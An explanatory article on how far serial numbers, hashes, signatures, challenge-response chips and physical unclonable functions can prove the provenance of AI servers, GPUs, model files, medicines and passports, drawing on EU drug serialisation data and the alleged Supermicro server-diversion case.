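# Can unique identifiers prove the provenance of hardware or AI model artefacts?

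## Identifiers, authentication and provenance

A unique identifier is a number, code or name that points to a record about one item, such as the serial number on a server or the name and version of an AI model. An item's provenance is where it came from, whether anyone has altered it, and who has held it since. Buyers, customs officers and regulators use identifiers to establish the provenance of medicines and aircraft parts, and the same question arises for the chips that run AI and for model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model. How much identifiers can help depends mostly on what happens when somebody copies one.

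Suppose a dealer offers a buyer a used AI server with a serial number on the case, and the buyer plans to run on it a model downloaded under a well-known name and version. The buyer can use the serial number to look up the manufacturer's record, which may list the configuration, build date and warranty status. The model's name leads to a web page with a description and a licence. The buyer now knows which records the server and the file are supposed to match, but not whether the server is the one in the manufacturer's record or the file is the model described on the page.

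In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on the developer forum of the chipmaker Nvidia, someone with two H100 cards (processors for AI data centres) wondered whether they were counterfeit or refurbished, because each had a "warranty void if removed" sticker over a screw. The person who replied advised putting the card into a special secure mode and running Nvidia's attestation software, which obtains a signed report from the device about its identity and the software it runs. If that works, the person wrote, the owner knows "to a degree of certainty".

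### Four claims in one word

"Provenance" bundles several claims together. In NIST's *provenance*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, the term takes in "the origin, development, ownership, location, and changes" of a system or component. Cloudaware's *SR-4 Provenance*, a software vendor's listing of the matching item in NIST's catalogue of security controls, has separate headings for identity, for tracking and tracing, for validation as genuine and unaltered, and for pedigree. A slightly different cut is more useful for judging what a given mechanism can prove:

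- identity: this is the item the record describes;
- origin: the stated maker made it;
- integrity: nobody has altered it;
- custody: these parties held it, at these times.

Counterfeit electronics show that some claims about a chip's provenance can be true while others are false. *Survey of techniques for the fight against counterfeit goods* (Baldini, Nai Fovino and colleagues, 2015) lists several kinds of fake circuit. A remarked chip may well come from the stated maker but carry a false part number or grade, so its origin is right but its identity is wrong. A cloned chip, built from a stolen or reverse-engineered design, fails on origin, and a tampered chip fails on integrity. A recycled chip is taken from old equipment and sold as new. It may be the right part from the right maker, but the seller has left its earlier use out of the custody history.

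Overproduction is a difficult case, in which a contract factory makes more chips than the design house ordered and sells the surplus. Baldini and colleagues count these chips as counterfeit only if the parts or materials differ from the genuine design; they treat identical ones as a matter of policing the contract. The same factory made the identical chips from the same design but without permission, so whether they count as the stated maker's depends on the contract, and no examination of the chips could settle it.

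Similarly, someone can upload a different AI model under a well-known model's name, or upload the real model with some of its weights changed.

### Tracking and authentication

The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) publishes *Anti-counterfeiting technology*, a guide to devices that companies can use against fakes. Its glossary defines authentication as the "process by which the claimed identity and attributes of a product are verified". Tracking and tracing means determining where a unique item is, has been, or is meant to go.

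*The Need for Global Standards and Solutions to Combat Counterfeiting*, a 2013 white paper from GS1, the not-for-profit body that administers barcode numbers, turns much the same distinction into questions for an inspector. The inspector asks whether the identifier is valid, whether the object has the security features it should have, where it is now and where it is headed, and where it was before and who held it. GS1 describes looking up the identifier as "arguably the most critical phase" of authenticating an object. That is reasonable for clumsy fakes, since the lookup may return a different company from the one on the box, but the lookup achieves very little against a competent copier, and the inspector then has to rely on the security features.

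Tracking also depends on authentication. When a warehouse scans a label, the database records the label's number, the place and the time, but not whether the label is on the right item. If a thief swaps the goods between two scans and puts the old label on the new goods, the number's history continues without a gap even though the label is now on the wrong box. An unbroken custody history is therefore evidence about an item only if somebody has checked, at each step, that the item was still the same one. NIST has a separate term for checked history, *pedigree*, which means validation of a product's composition and provenance. This validation gives more assurance that a supplier's claims are true.

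### Why a copied number passes

Identifiers in GS1's system are unique because of how they are issued. GS1 assigns each member company a prefix that no other company has, and the company numbers its products under that prefix. GS1 maintains the allocation rules and the register, and if everyone follows the rules, no two entries in the register are the same. This uniqueness applies only to the register and does not prevent someone from printing the same number on other boxes.

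Looking up an identifier does not show whether it was copied from another object. Under ISO's *Security and resilience* (2022), an international standard for systems that identify and authenticate objects, a "trusted verification function" establishes whether the identifier exists within the system. A copied identifier passes this check because it matches one already in the system. The standard lists duplicate codes and substitution among the common frauds.

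Let *s* be the string that a reader takes from an item, and let *V*(*s*) be the result of the system's check. A clone is an item that presents the same *s*. Because the check uses only *s*, it returns the same *V*(*s*), so any check that accepts the genuine item also accepts the clone. A long, random *s* stops a counterfeiter from guessing valid strings, but it doesn't prevent cloning, because a counterfeiter who owns one genuine item can copy its string.

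Electronic identifiers can also be copied. In *Protecting EPC Tags*, Michahelles and Lehtonen describe a small transmitter that a counterfeiter could build from standard components and put on a pallet of fake goods. It would send out the product code and chip number of a legitimate radio tag, and the tag reader could not detect the difference. They thought the device was too expensive to be worth using except on valuable pallets, and they still recommended serialised chip numbers as an interim proof of authenticity. In *How to Secure Supply Chains Against Counterfeit Products Using Low-Cost RFID*, Lehtonen (2009) says that cheap radio tags in general do not allow secure authentication unless the problem of cloning is addressed.

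A plain number is more useful if the verdict depends on earlier scans as well as on *s*. If a number appears in Rotterdam an hour after it appeared in Singapore, at least one of the two items is false. Lehtonen found that methods of this kind can reliably detect cloned tags when a supply chain traces its products, though gaps in the scan data cause both false alarms and missed clones. Conflicting scans alone don't show which item is the clone, and there may be no conflict if the genuine item goes unscanned or has been destroyed.

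To tell a genuine item from a copy on the spot, an inspector needs a feature that the copier can't reproduce, which can be physical. EUIPO's *Unique Identifier Marks* describes small coloured patches that a printing process scatters at random over a package. A camera on the production line records each pattern, and an inspector later compares the package with the stored record. A unique pattern may still be possible to imitate, however. *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (2026) deals with the small hardware flaws that give each radio transmitter a slightly different signal, and separates two requirements. Two transmitters must look different at the receiver's precision, which the randomness of the flaws alone does not guarantee, and an attacker must be unable to imitate a given transmitter's signal.

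Alternatively the thing the copier lacks can be a secret number, a private key, inside a chip.

Either way, the feature also needs a binding that ties it to the item, so that nobody can move it to another. Baldini and colleagues mention counterfeiters who refill discarded genuine medicine packs with fake ingredients. Every feature of such a pack would pass inspection, because the pack is genuine. Swapping the label on a server similarly puts a genuine label on the wrong item.

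### Hashes, signatures, certificates and challenges

Most of the secret-based methods use four building blocks.

A hash is a short value computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character value that begins 2cf24dba. The hash of "Hello", which differs by one bit in the usual encoding, begins 185f8db3. A buyer who has the right hash from a trustworthy source can compute the hash of the downloaded file and check that the two match. If the hash comes from the same web page as the file, a match is much weaker evidence, since anyone who replaced the file could have replaced the hash as well.

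A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for given data, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA method, the maker publishes the numbers 3 and 33 and keeps the number 7 private. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the maker raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A checker cubes 16, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the hash of the file. If somebody had altered the file so that its hash was 5, the two numbers would not match. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 7 by trial. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, and they are secure only as long as nobody can work out the private number from the public ones.

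The checker still has to know that 3 and 33 belong to the maker and not to an impostor. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device, person or organisation. Electronic passports are a good example because the whole chain is public. Under ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2015), the specification from the UN's civil aviation agency, each country has a top-level signing key. The country uses it to sign the certificate of a "document signer", whose key signs the data on the passport chip. A border system checks the links in order. No signature can establish trust in the top-level key itself, so ICAO requires the receiving state to establish that trust before using the key.

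Everything described so far is static data, which can be copied in full. Suppose a label reads "server 4711, made by X" and carries X's valid signature. If a counterfeiter photographs the label and prints a thousand copies, the signature is valid on every copy because the words X signed are unchanged. In its summary of the passport signature check, ICAO warns that the check "does not prevent an exact copy". Privacy by Design's *Passive Authentication (PA)* describes how someone can copy all the data from a genuine passport, including the signature, to a blank chip, and the clone will pass the check.

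Challenge and response closes this gap. The checker sends a fresh random value, and the item must return an answer that depends on it. In the passport version, which ICAO calls Active Authentication, the border system sends the chip a random 8-byte value. The chip signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip, and the system checks the signature with the public key. That public key is part of the data the country signed, so an impostor can't substitute another.

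Replaying a recorded answer fails when the checker sends a different challenge. In the toy example, an eavesdropper may record that the genuine chip returns 16 for the challenge 4. If the checker next sends 5, the right answer is 14, so a fake that replays 16 is rejected. With only 33 possible challenges, a patient eavesdropper could soon record every answer. An 8-byte challenge has about 18 billion billion possible values, so somebody who had recorded the answers to a million challenges would have roughly one chance in 18 trillion of having the answer to the next one.

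A correct answer proves only that something with access to the private key answered just now. If an attacker has extracted the key, a clone can answer too, and a fake with a radio link could pass the challenge on to a genuine chip elsewhere. Binding the chip to the object that carries it is again a separate step. For passports, the border system compares the lines printed on the data page with the signed copy on the chip, which reveals a genuine chip in the wrong booklet.

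ICAO requires the signature on passports but makes the challenge, which protects against cloning, optional. Its current page on system requirements for passport checks still lets the issuing state decide whether to include that protection. A passport can therefore meet the specification even if its chip can be cloned. Designers of identifiers for AI hardware also have to choose whether to include protection against cloning.

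### One chip, any number of files

All of this works for a chip because a chip is a single object that can be in only one place, so two simultaneous sightings in different places prove that something is wrong. A chip can also hold a private key that its owner can use but not read out. A dealer who hands the server to the buyer no longer has it.

Anyone who can read a model file can make a perfect copy with the same hash, and no test of the bits can show which came first. A secret inside the file would be copied with it, so a challenge-response test can show at most that the responder has the file. EUIPO's physical markers depend on being inseparable from the product, whereas anyone who holds a model file can edit it.

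Custody also means something different for files. Ecma International, a standards body, includes the chain of custody in its definition of provenance for software components. Such a chain can record who passed a file to whom, but it can't show that nobody else has a copy, since every party on the list may have kept one.

In one respect, however, files are easier to identify than hardware. A file's hash is computed from its contents, so nobody has to attach it and keep it attached, as with a server's serial number, and nobody can remove it. If the maker has signed the hash, the buyer can download the model from a stranger's website and be as sure of its origin and integrity as if it had come straight from the maker. But the hash identifies only those exact contents, so changing one weight out of billions gives the file a new hash with no visible relation to the old one.

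## Serial numbers on goods, servers and chips

Serialisation means giving each item its own identifier, whereas a batch number may cover thousands of items. Prescription medicines in the EU are a good case study, because the law sets out each step and the organisations that run the system publish how often scans raise alerts. Makers of AI servers also give their machines serial numbers. In a New York criminal case over servers with Nvidia chips, prosecutors allege that smugglers put serial-number stickers on non-working replicas to deceive inspectors.

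### From the packing line to the pharmacy

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016), which has applied since February 2019, requires manufacturers to give each pack a randomised serial number of up to 20 characters. The chance of guessing a serial number must be "negligible", and in any case below one in 10,000. If manufacturers numbered packs in sequence, a counterfeiter who bought pack 1041 could be fairly sure that 1042 and 1043 were valid too.

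In practice, the limit restricts what share of the possible serial numbers can be valid. Suppose a maker has a million packs of one medicine on the market. Ten-digit serial numbers allow 10 billion possibilities, so a random guess is right once in 10,000 tries, which just fails to meet the limit. With eleven digits, a guess is right once in 100,000 tries. A counterfeiter who printed 100,000 packs with made-up eleven-digit numbers could expect about one of them to pass.

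The manufacturer prints the serial number, product code, batch number and expiry date on the pack in a square two-dimensional barcode. Except on very small packs, the product code and serial number also appear in ordinary characters. The pack also needs an anti-tampering device, such as a seal, which links the number on the box to the medicine inside by showing whether anyone has opened the pack.

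Before the pack goes on sale, the company that holds the marketing authorisation uploads the number to a repository of national databases connected by a central hub. The databases must reject a second upload of the same product code and serial number.

When a patient collects the medicine, the pharmacist checks the seal and scans the barcode. The identifier counts as authentic if the repository contains an *active* identifier with the same product code and serial number. The pharmacist then decommissions it, which changes its status so that any later check fails. A pharmacy can reverse this only at the same premises, within ten days, and if the pack has not gone to a patient. If a check fails, the system raises an alert. The pharmacist must not supply the pack if the result suggests the pack may not be authentic.

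Decommissioning partly solves the problem of copied numbers, because each number is accepted only once at the pharmacy counter. But a counterfeit pack will still pass if it is scanned before the genuine pack whose number it copies.

The check is weaker earlier in the supply chain. Wholesalers must verify only packs that customers return and packs from sellers other than the maker, the authorisation holder or a wholesaler under contract to that holder. An ordinary verification also leaves the number active, because the regulation requires the system to allow repeated checks. Two wholesalers could therefore check two packs with the same number, and both would pass.

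### The American system

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires a similar code on each pack, containing a product code, a serial number of up to 20 characters, a lot number and an expiry date. It sets no numerical limit on how guessable the serial number may be, and there is no central repository of valid numbers. Each seller passes transaction data to the buyer, and a pharmacy that suspects a pack can ask the manufacturer whether the code matches one it assigned.

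*Evaluation of Decentralized Verifiable Credentials to Authenticate Authorized Trading Partners* describes a pilot of an app for sending such requests. In one round, two dispensers scanned 39 synthetic packs, and the app submitted the request and received a status update every time. It also identified all the expired packs. These results are good evidence that the messages get through, but little evidence that the app can detect clones, because the manufacturer would recognise their copied numbers as its own.

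The bigger difference from Europe is that the Act does not require pharmacies to scan every pack and retire its number when they dispense it. A clone can therefore reach a patient without anyone checking whether its number has already been used, unless someone had reason to be suspicious. The American system relies more on transaction records, which a dishonest trader can forge.

### Alerts and false alerts

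The European system produced many false alerts when it began. In 2019 the European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), the industry body that runs the hub, put the false-alert rate at 3%, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. EMVO warned that up to 2,000 products might run short if pharmacies refused every pack that set off an alert. It wanted false alerts cut at least a hundredfold before pharmacies applied the rule strictly.

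EMVO later set a target alert rate of less than 0.05%. By March 2024 seven countries were still well above it, at 0.16% to 1.17%, according to the European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024). Six member states still let pharmacists dispense packs that had raised an alert. By December 2025 the rate for the whole system had fallen to 0.08%, less than half its January 2023 level, according to Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update*.

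Finland's alert rate is lower still. Fimvo (2026), which runs the Finnish part of the system, reports about one alert for every 10,000 verifications in 2025. Finnish users carry out about 450,000 verifications on a typical weekday, so there are about 45 alerts a day across the country, compared with 13,500 at the 3% rate of 2019. People can follow up 45 alerts one by one.

All of these rates except the 3% count every alert, true or false. Calculating a false-alert rate would require knowing how many alerts turned out to be fakes, and Europe has no reliable count because member states confirm cases differently and nobody collects all the results centrally. The European Commission reports only 11 confirmed cases since 2019 among medicines with an EU-wide authorisation. The system handles about 14 billion transactions a year, so an alert rate of 0.08% on all of them would mean roughly 11 million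 alerts. The two figures don't cover the same set of medicines, but the gap is so large that almost all the alerts are probably false.

EMVO cites three main causes: errors in the data that companies upload, faulty scanners, and double decommissioning. Double decommissioning complicates the search for clones. If a pharmacist accidentally scans the same pack out twice, the database receives two requests to retire one number, just as it would if a genuine pack and a copy were each scanned out once.

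False alerts also lead people to scan less. Some pharmacists admitted to the Commission's consultants that they dispensed packs without decommissioning them because the alerts caused delays and annoyed patients. In September 2023, about 26% of medicines with the safety features left the pharmacy without being decommissioned. By December 2025, the decommissioning rate had risen to 90%.

Hospitals complain about the labour of scanning thousands of packs individually. An expert group of the member states has proposed a combined code for a whole consignment, so that one scan would cover many packs. This would save a good deal of time, but hospitals would have to trust that the packs in the box are the ones on the list, since nobody would have scanned them separately.

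### What duplicate scans can detect

Suppose that *m* packs carry the same valid number, counting the genuine one, and that each has a probability *p* of being scanned, independently of the others. A conflict appears only if at least two of them are scanned. The chance that none is scanned is (1 − *p*)^*m*. The chance of exactly one scan is *m* · *p* · (1 − *p*)^(*m* − 1), because any of the *m* packs could be the one. That leaves

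P(at least two scans) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m* − *m* · *p* · (1 − *p*)^(*m* − 1).

If ten packs each have a one-in-ten chance of being scanned, the probability that none is scanned is about 35%, and the probability that exactly one is scanned is about 39%. The remaining 26% is the chance that two or more are scanned, which creates a conflict.

| Packs sharing one number | 1 in 100 scanned | 1 in 10 scanned | 9 in 10 scanned |
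|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 1% | 81% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 26% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The result depends mainly on the expected number of scans, *m* times *p*. Ten packs with a 10% scan rate and a hundred packs with a 1% scan rate both give one expected scan and about a 26% chance of a conflict.

A careful counterfeiter would copy many numbers once each rather than one number a hundred times. If 10% of packs are scanned, each pair of genuine pack and clone has only a 1% chance of producing a conflict. But a counterfeiter who clones 1,000 numbers should expect about ten conflicts, and the chance of producing none is about one in 23,000. The counterfeiter must also handle 1,000 genuine packs, or bribe someone with access to the data, to get valid numbers. So duplicate detection is poor at stopping a single fake but fairly good at revealing a large operation, provided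 somebody investigates the conflicts.

Assuming that scans are independent overstates the chance of detecting a clone, because counterfeiters choose where to sell. The 90% decommissioning rate applies to the legal supply chain, and illegal websites do not scan packs. If a pharmacy scans a genuine pack and an illegal website posts its clone to a customer, the chance of a conflict is zero. Most of the falsified medicines that European authorities have detected were in the illegal supply chain.

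The system can also flag the wrong pack. If the clone reaches a pharmacy first, the system accepts it and retires the number. The genuine pack then triggers the alert, and a pharmacist who follows the rules rejects it. Someone has to examine both packs or trace their origins to tell which is genuine, and by then the patient may have taken the fake.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

A pharmacist with a scanner usually checks medicines, and the seller is usually honest. In the Supermicro case, however, prosecutors allege that the people being inspected had prepared the goods specially for the inspectors' visit.

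In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a firm in Southeast Asia, which the court papers call Company-1, ordered servers from Supermicro as though for its own use. The servers contained graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, of types that need a US licence for export to China. Prosecutors say a logistics company in Southeast Asia repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China.

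According to the Justice Department's release, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports often give the $2.5 billion as the value of the servers that went to China, rather than of the servers Company-1 bought.

Orders on this scale attracted attention inside Supermicro, whose compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. They also allege that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

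The auditors also expected to see the servers. The real ones had already left for China, so the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines. Some were on display for a company audit in August 2025. According to the indictment, as reported by the Californian broadcaster KION, one auditor did not look at the replicas in person. The auditor was off-site being entertained at Company-1's expense, and Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers.

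In December 2025 the US Commerce Department visited to check for itself that the exported servers were where they should be. Prosecutors say that before the visit, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the boxes and the dummies, and then repacked the dummies in Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection.

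Tom's Hardware reports that workers moved the stickers from genuine servers to the dummy shells. The Justice Department's release mentions only that stickers were removed and attached, not where they came from, so they may have been originals or reprints. Either way, an inspector with a list of serial numbers would have found a match. If the stickers were originals, making them impossible to forge would not have exposed the swap, unless peeling them off had visibly damaged them.

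On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and to a fourth count concerning obstruction of justice. The plea establishes Sun's guilt on those counts but does not prove the case against anyone else, and the details about the stickers still come from the prosecution's account. Sentencing is due in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

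Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant, and maintains that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment, which adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who is also a fugitive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) accuses Shao of using several companies to hide that server orders were for a firm called Megaspeed and for customers in China. The only published date for Liaw's trial is in a business website article, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), which reports a move from November 2026 to March 2027. The article predates the new indictment, so the date may well change again.

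### Numbers that software reads from a chip

An inspector who plugged in a few of the dummies would have quickly found that they did not work. Switching a server on also lets the inspector read more numbers. Chip makers can permanently store an identifier in a chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it, with each fuse representing a 0 or a 1. Nvidia's management software can list a serial number for each GPU in a running machine, along with a longer identifier.

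These numbers have advantages over a sticker. Heat from a hair dryer won't remove them, and an inspector can collect thousands of them over a network in a few minutes. They also reveal more about what is inside the box. A typical AI server holds eight GPUs, and if somebody replaces all eight with cheaper ones, the serial number on the case stays the same but the list of the GPUs' own numbers changes.

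An inspector sees a chip's serial number only after it has passed through several layers of software. The chip's firmware reads the number from the fuses, a driver gets it from the firmware, and a program prints what the driver returns. If the owner of the machine has modified the driver, the program will print whatever number the owner has chosen, even if the fuses cannot be altered.

Suppose a smuggler fills a warehouse with cheap working computers instead of non-working replicas. Each one runs a small program that imitates Nvidia's tool and displays the serial numbers of eight GPUs that are now in China. Each computer costs more than an empty case but far less than the real server. An inspector who compares the numbers on the screen with the sales records will find that they all match.

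Inspectors can bring their own software on a memory stick, which helps because it replaces the driver and the display program, but they still rely on the inspected machine's firmware. Timing a demanding calculation would help more, because a cheap computer cannot keep up with eight modern GPUs, but this shows only what kind of chip is present, not which individual chip it is. In a remote inspection, a file of serial numbers sent by the owner is no better evidence than a typed list.

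In all these cases the number is static, unauthenticated data, like the text on a printed label. Authenticating the chip itself would require a challenge-response check, like the one used for passport chips.

### A central registry of chips

Proposals for enforcing export controls on AI chips sometimes include a central registry. The chip maker would enter every chip's serial number when it left the factory, and each seller and buyer would report when the chip changed hands. The authorities could then look up who was supposed to have any given chip.

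Such a registry would make some frauds harder. If a company claimed the same thousand chips in two countries, the registry would contain duplicate numbers. Inspectors could also pick numbers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips. If an owner has sold a tenth of its chips to a smuggler and an inspector picks 30 at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%.

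That calculation assumes that the inspector can tell a missing chip from a present one. If the owner can produce a replica with the right sticker, or a computer that displays the right number, neither a sample of 30 nor one of 3,000 would find anything missing. The registry also contains only what people report. In the Supermicro case, the alleged false documents named Company-1 as the end user, and a registry that relied on them would have listed Company-1 as the owner of servers that were already in China.

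Someone avoiding the registry can also try to keep anyone from looking a chip up. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* described a scheme in which GPUs went to several US warehouses, where workers replaced the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. The shipping papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts.

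The complaint accuses Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, of directing this work. Gong is charged with conspiring to smuggle goods, and another businessman, Benlin Yuan, is charged with conspiring to break export-control law. Both were in custody when the Justice Department announced the case. In the wider investigation, Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs.

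The stickers in the warehouse gave the dummy servers the right numbers so that a lookup would succeed, whereas the SANDKYAN labels gave the GPUs a name dull enough that no officer would think of looking them up. The number inside the chip could be quite useful here, since changing a label does nothing to the chip. A customs officer who put one of the cards into a government computer would probably see an Nvidia model name and serial number on the screen. The driver would come from the officer's own computer, so to fool it, a smuggler would have had to tamper with the firmware on every card.

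### Where plain numbers work well

Many uses of serial numbers don't involve anyone trying to deceive. When a manufacturer recalls a faulty batch, both the manufacturer and any pharmacist holding a pack from it want that pack found, and neither gains from a false number. The preamble to the EU rules, published on EUR-Lex, gives easier recalls, withdrawals and returns as a reason for including the batch number and expiry date in the code. The repository can also mark a pack as recalled or stolen, so the next person to scan it finds out.

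Looking up a record also catches fraudsters who print details that do not match it. For *A randomised survey of the quality of antibiotics and other essential medicines*, a study of medicines on sale in Indonesia, researchers asked manufacturers to check samples against their production records, and 44 of 79 companies did so. Most of the confirmed fakes had expiry dates that did not match the genuine batch numbers, yet most also passed the laboratory quality tests. The researchers suspect that criminals were printing later dates on the packaging of genuine medicines that were still in good condition. Comparing the packaging with the maker's records reveals this fraud, which a chemical test would miss. The EU repository holds the expiry date of every pack, so a scan there could also reveal it.

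Serial numbers give investigators a starting point. The EU repository must keep a record of every operation on an identifier and of who carried it out. If a duplicate turns up, an investigator can find the pharmacy that used the number first and ask where its pack came from. The European Commission published survey answers from 19 national authorities, all of which use the system for investigations. The system works less well across borders, because in practice an authority cannot immediately get the full trail from other countries.

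It is harder to say whether serialisation has reduced the number of fakes. The Commission thinks that the rules have raised the cost of falsification and kept illegal products out of pharmacies. But the national authorities that answered the survey all considered their supply chains safe before the rules existed, and nobody had kept consistent earlier records of falsified medicines. The claim about pharmacies is plausible but unproven, because there is no baseline and so few cases have been confirmed since. The claim about cost is easier to believe, because invented numbers almost never pass and copying real ones at scale produces conflicts.

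The Supermicro inspections made smuggling more expensive in much the same way. If the prosecutors are right, the smugglers needed thousands of replicas, warehouses to store them, and people to change the stickers. A business buying $2.5 billion worth of servers could probably afford that. The scheme also produced evidence for the investigators, who have a video of two people in a warehouse with a hair dryer.

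## Tags and chips that are hard to copy

Anyone who can read a plain serial number can copy it onto another item. To make copying harder, a manufacturer can give each item a secret key that never leaves its chip, or measure tiny irregularities that even the factory can't reproduce on purpose. But researchers have cloned commercial tags of both kinds, and a thief can move a genuine tag to a fake item without copying anything.

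### Radio tags that only broadcast a number

The cheapest radio tags on pallets and goods have no battery. They draw power from the reader's signal and send back a stored number, the Electronic Product Code (EPC). *Strengthening EPC Tags Against Cloning* (Juels, 2005) points out that these tags send their code to any reader that queries them, and that readers accept the code without checking that the tag is genuine. *Shoehorning Security into the EPC Standard* (Bailey and Juels, 2006) says the standard behind the tags had "essentially none" of the usual cryptography for authentication. Juels imagined a shipping company that wants to steal the medicines it is carrying in tamper-proof cases. Without opening the cases, the company could prepare fake ones with cloned tags and swap them while the real ones are in its custody.

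The US government put tags of this type into identity documents. Koscher, Juels and colleagues, in *EPC RFID Tags in Security Applications*, tested the US Passport Card, introduced in 2008 for land and sea crossings, and a Washington State driving licence that is also valid for border crossings. After a single read, they could copy either document's readable data onto a tag that anyone can buy. In ideal conditions, they could read the originals from 50 metres away.

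In the documents that Koscher and colleagues tested, the tag's factory-set identifier held only a generic code for the manufacturer and model, although the Department of Homeland Security had called this identifier a "powerful tool" against cloning. A unique factory number would have made it harder to copy the data onto a blank tag, but a programmable radio device could still have imitated the tag. A copied card would not necessarily get an impostor across the border, because the officer also sees a stored photograph of the holder.

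Juels found a way to make the existing tags provide some authentication. Each tag has a "kill" command that permanently disables it, protected by a secret 32-bit PIN. If the reader supplies too little power for the tag to disable itself, the tag returns an error message when the PIN is right and ignores the command when the PIN is wrong. A reader that has the PIN can therefore test whether the tag holds the same one. Someone who has only scanned the tag would have about a one in 4 billion chance of guessing the PIN.

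A clone could accept every PIN, so the reader mixes in some wrong ones. If the reader sends one right PIN and nine wrong ones in random order, a clone that accepts just one has a one-in-ten chance of choosing correctly. Koscher and colleagues got the method to work on real tags, though with some technical difficulty. A revised standard with its own security features followed, according to RFID Journal's *Gen2v2 Ensures Tags Are Authentic* (2014).

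### Tags with a secret key

More expensive tags use challenge and response. In a shared-key design, the tag and the checker hold the same key. The checker sends a random number, both sides combine it with the key, and the checker compares the results. The circuits are fairly cheap, but anyone who has the key to check a tag can also clone it. The maker can instead keep the keys on its own server and have shops forward each tag's answer there. Then only the server needs to be trustworthy, but nobody can check a tag without a connection.

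In a public-key design, the tag signs the challenge, as a passport chip does, and the checker needs only the public key and a certificate from the maker. AI chips work the same way. Signing takes more computation, and in 2005 Juels expected that small tags would be unable to run even the lightest schemes for quite some time.

| Design | What a key stolen from one tag exposes | What data stolen from an offline checker exposes |
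|---|---|---|
| One shared key for all tags | Every tag | Every tag |
| A different shared key for each tag | That tag | Every tag the checker can verify |
| A private key for each tag | That tag | No tag |

The public-key design still depends on the maker's signing key. Whoever steals that key can certify any number of new fakes.

Keys also have to be long enough. Juels describes a Texas Instruments tag that served as a theft deterrent in tens of millions of cars and was also in more than six million payment devices. Juels and others at Johns Hopkins University and RSA Laboratories were able to clone it because its key had only 40 bits. A machine that tries a billion keys a second would get through all of the roughly 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in 18 minutes, but would need about 10 billion trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

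A long key doesn't help if someone with a laboratory can read it from the chip's permanent memory. This risk was one of the reasons for developing physical unclonable functions.

### Randomness from the factory

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit or surface whose random manufacturing variation produces responses that are hard to reproduce in another item. Becker's *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* dates the first proposals, which used the way light scatters in a material, to 2001. In 2002 Gassend and colleagues introduced the first silicon version, which measured how fast loops of logic gates oscillate. Lee and colleagues proposed the arbiter design, a race between two signals, in 2004, and Guajardo and colleagues described a memory-based design in 2007.

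The memory-based design uses static random-access memory (SRAM), which most digital chips already contain. Each cell stores a 0 or a 1 by holding two halves of a small circuit in opposite states. The halves are meant to be identical, but their transistors switch on at slightly different voltages, so most cells tend to repeat their own start-up value each time the power comes on. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026) explain in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* that the cell's address acts as the challenge and its start-up value as the response.

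A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates whose output keeps flipping between 0 and 1. Loops built to the same design run at slightly different speeds, and the chip gets one bit by comparing the speeds of two loops. Sixteen loops give 120 pairs but only about 44 bits of information, because anyone who knows the order of the loops from fastest to slowest knows the results of all 120 comparisons, and there are only about 21 trillion possible orders.

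In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through a series of stages, often 64. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals go straight through one stage or swap paths. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on which signal arrives first. With 64 stages there are 2^64 possible challenges, as many as in the passport check.

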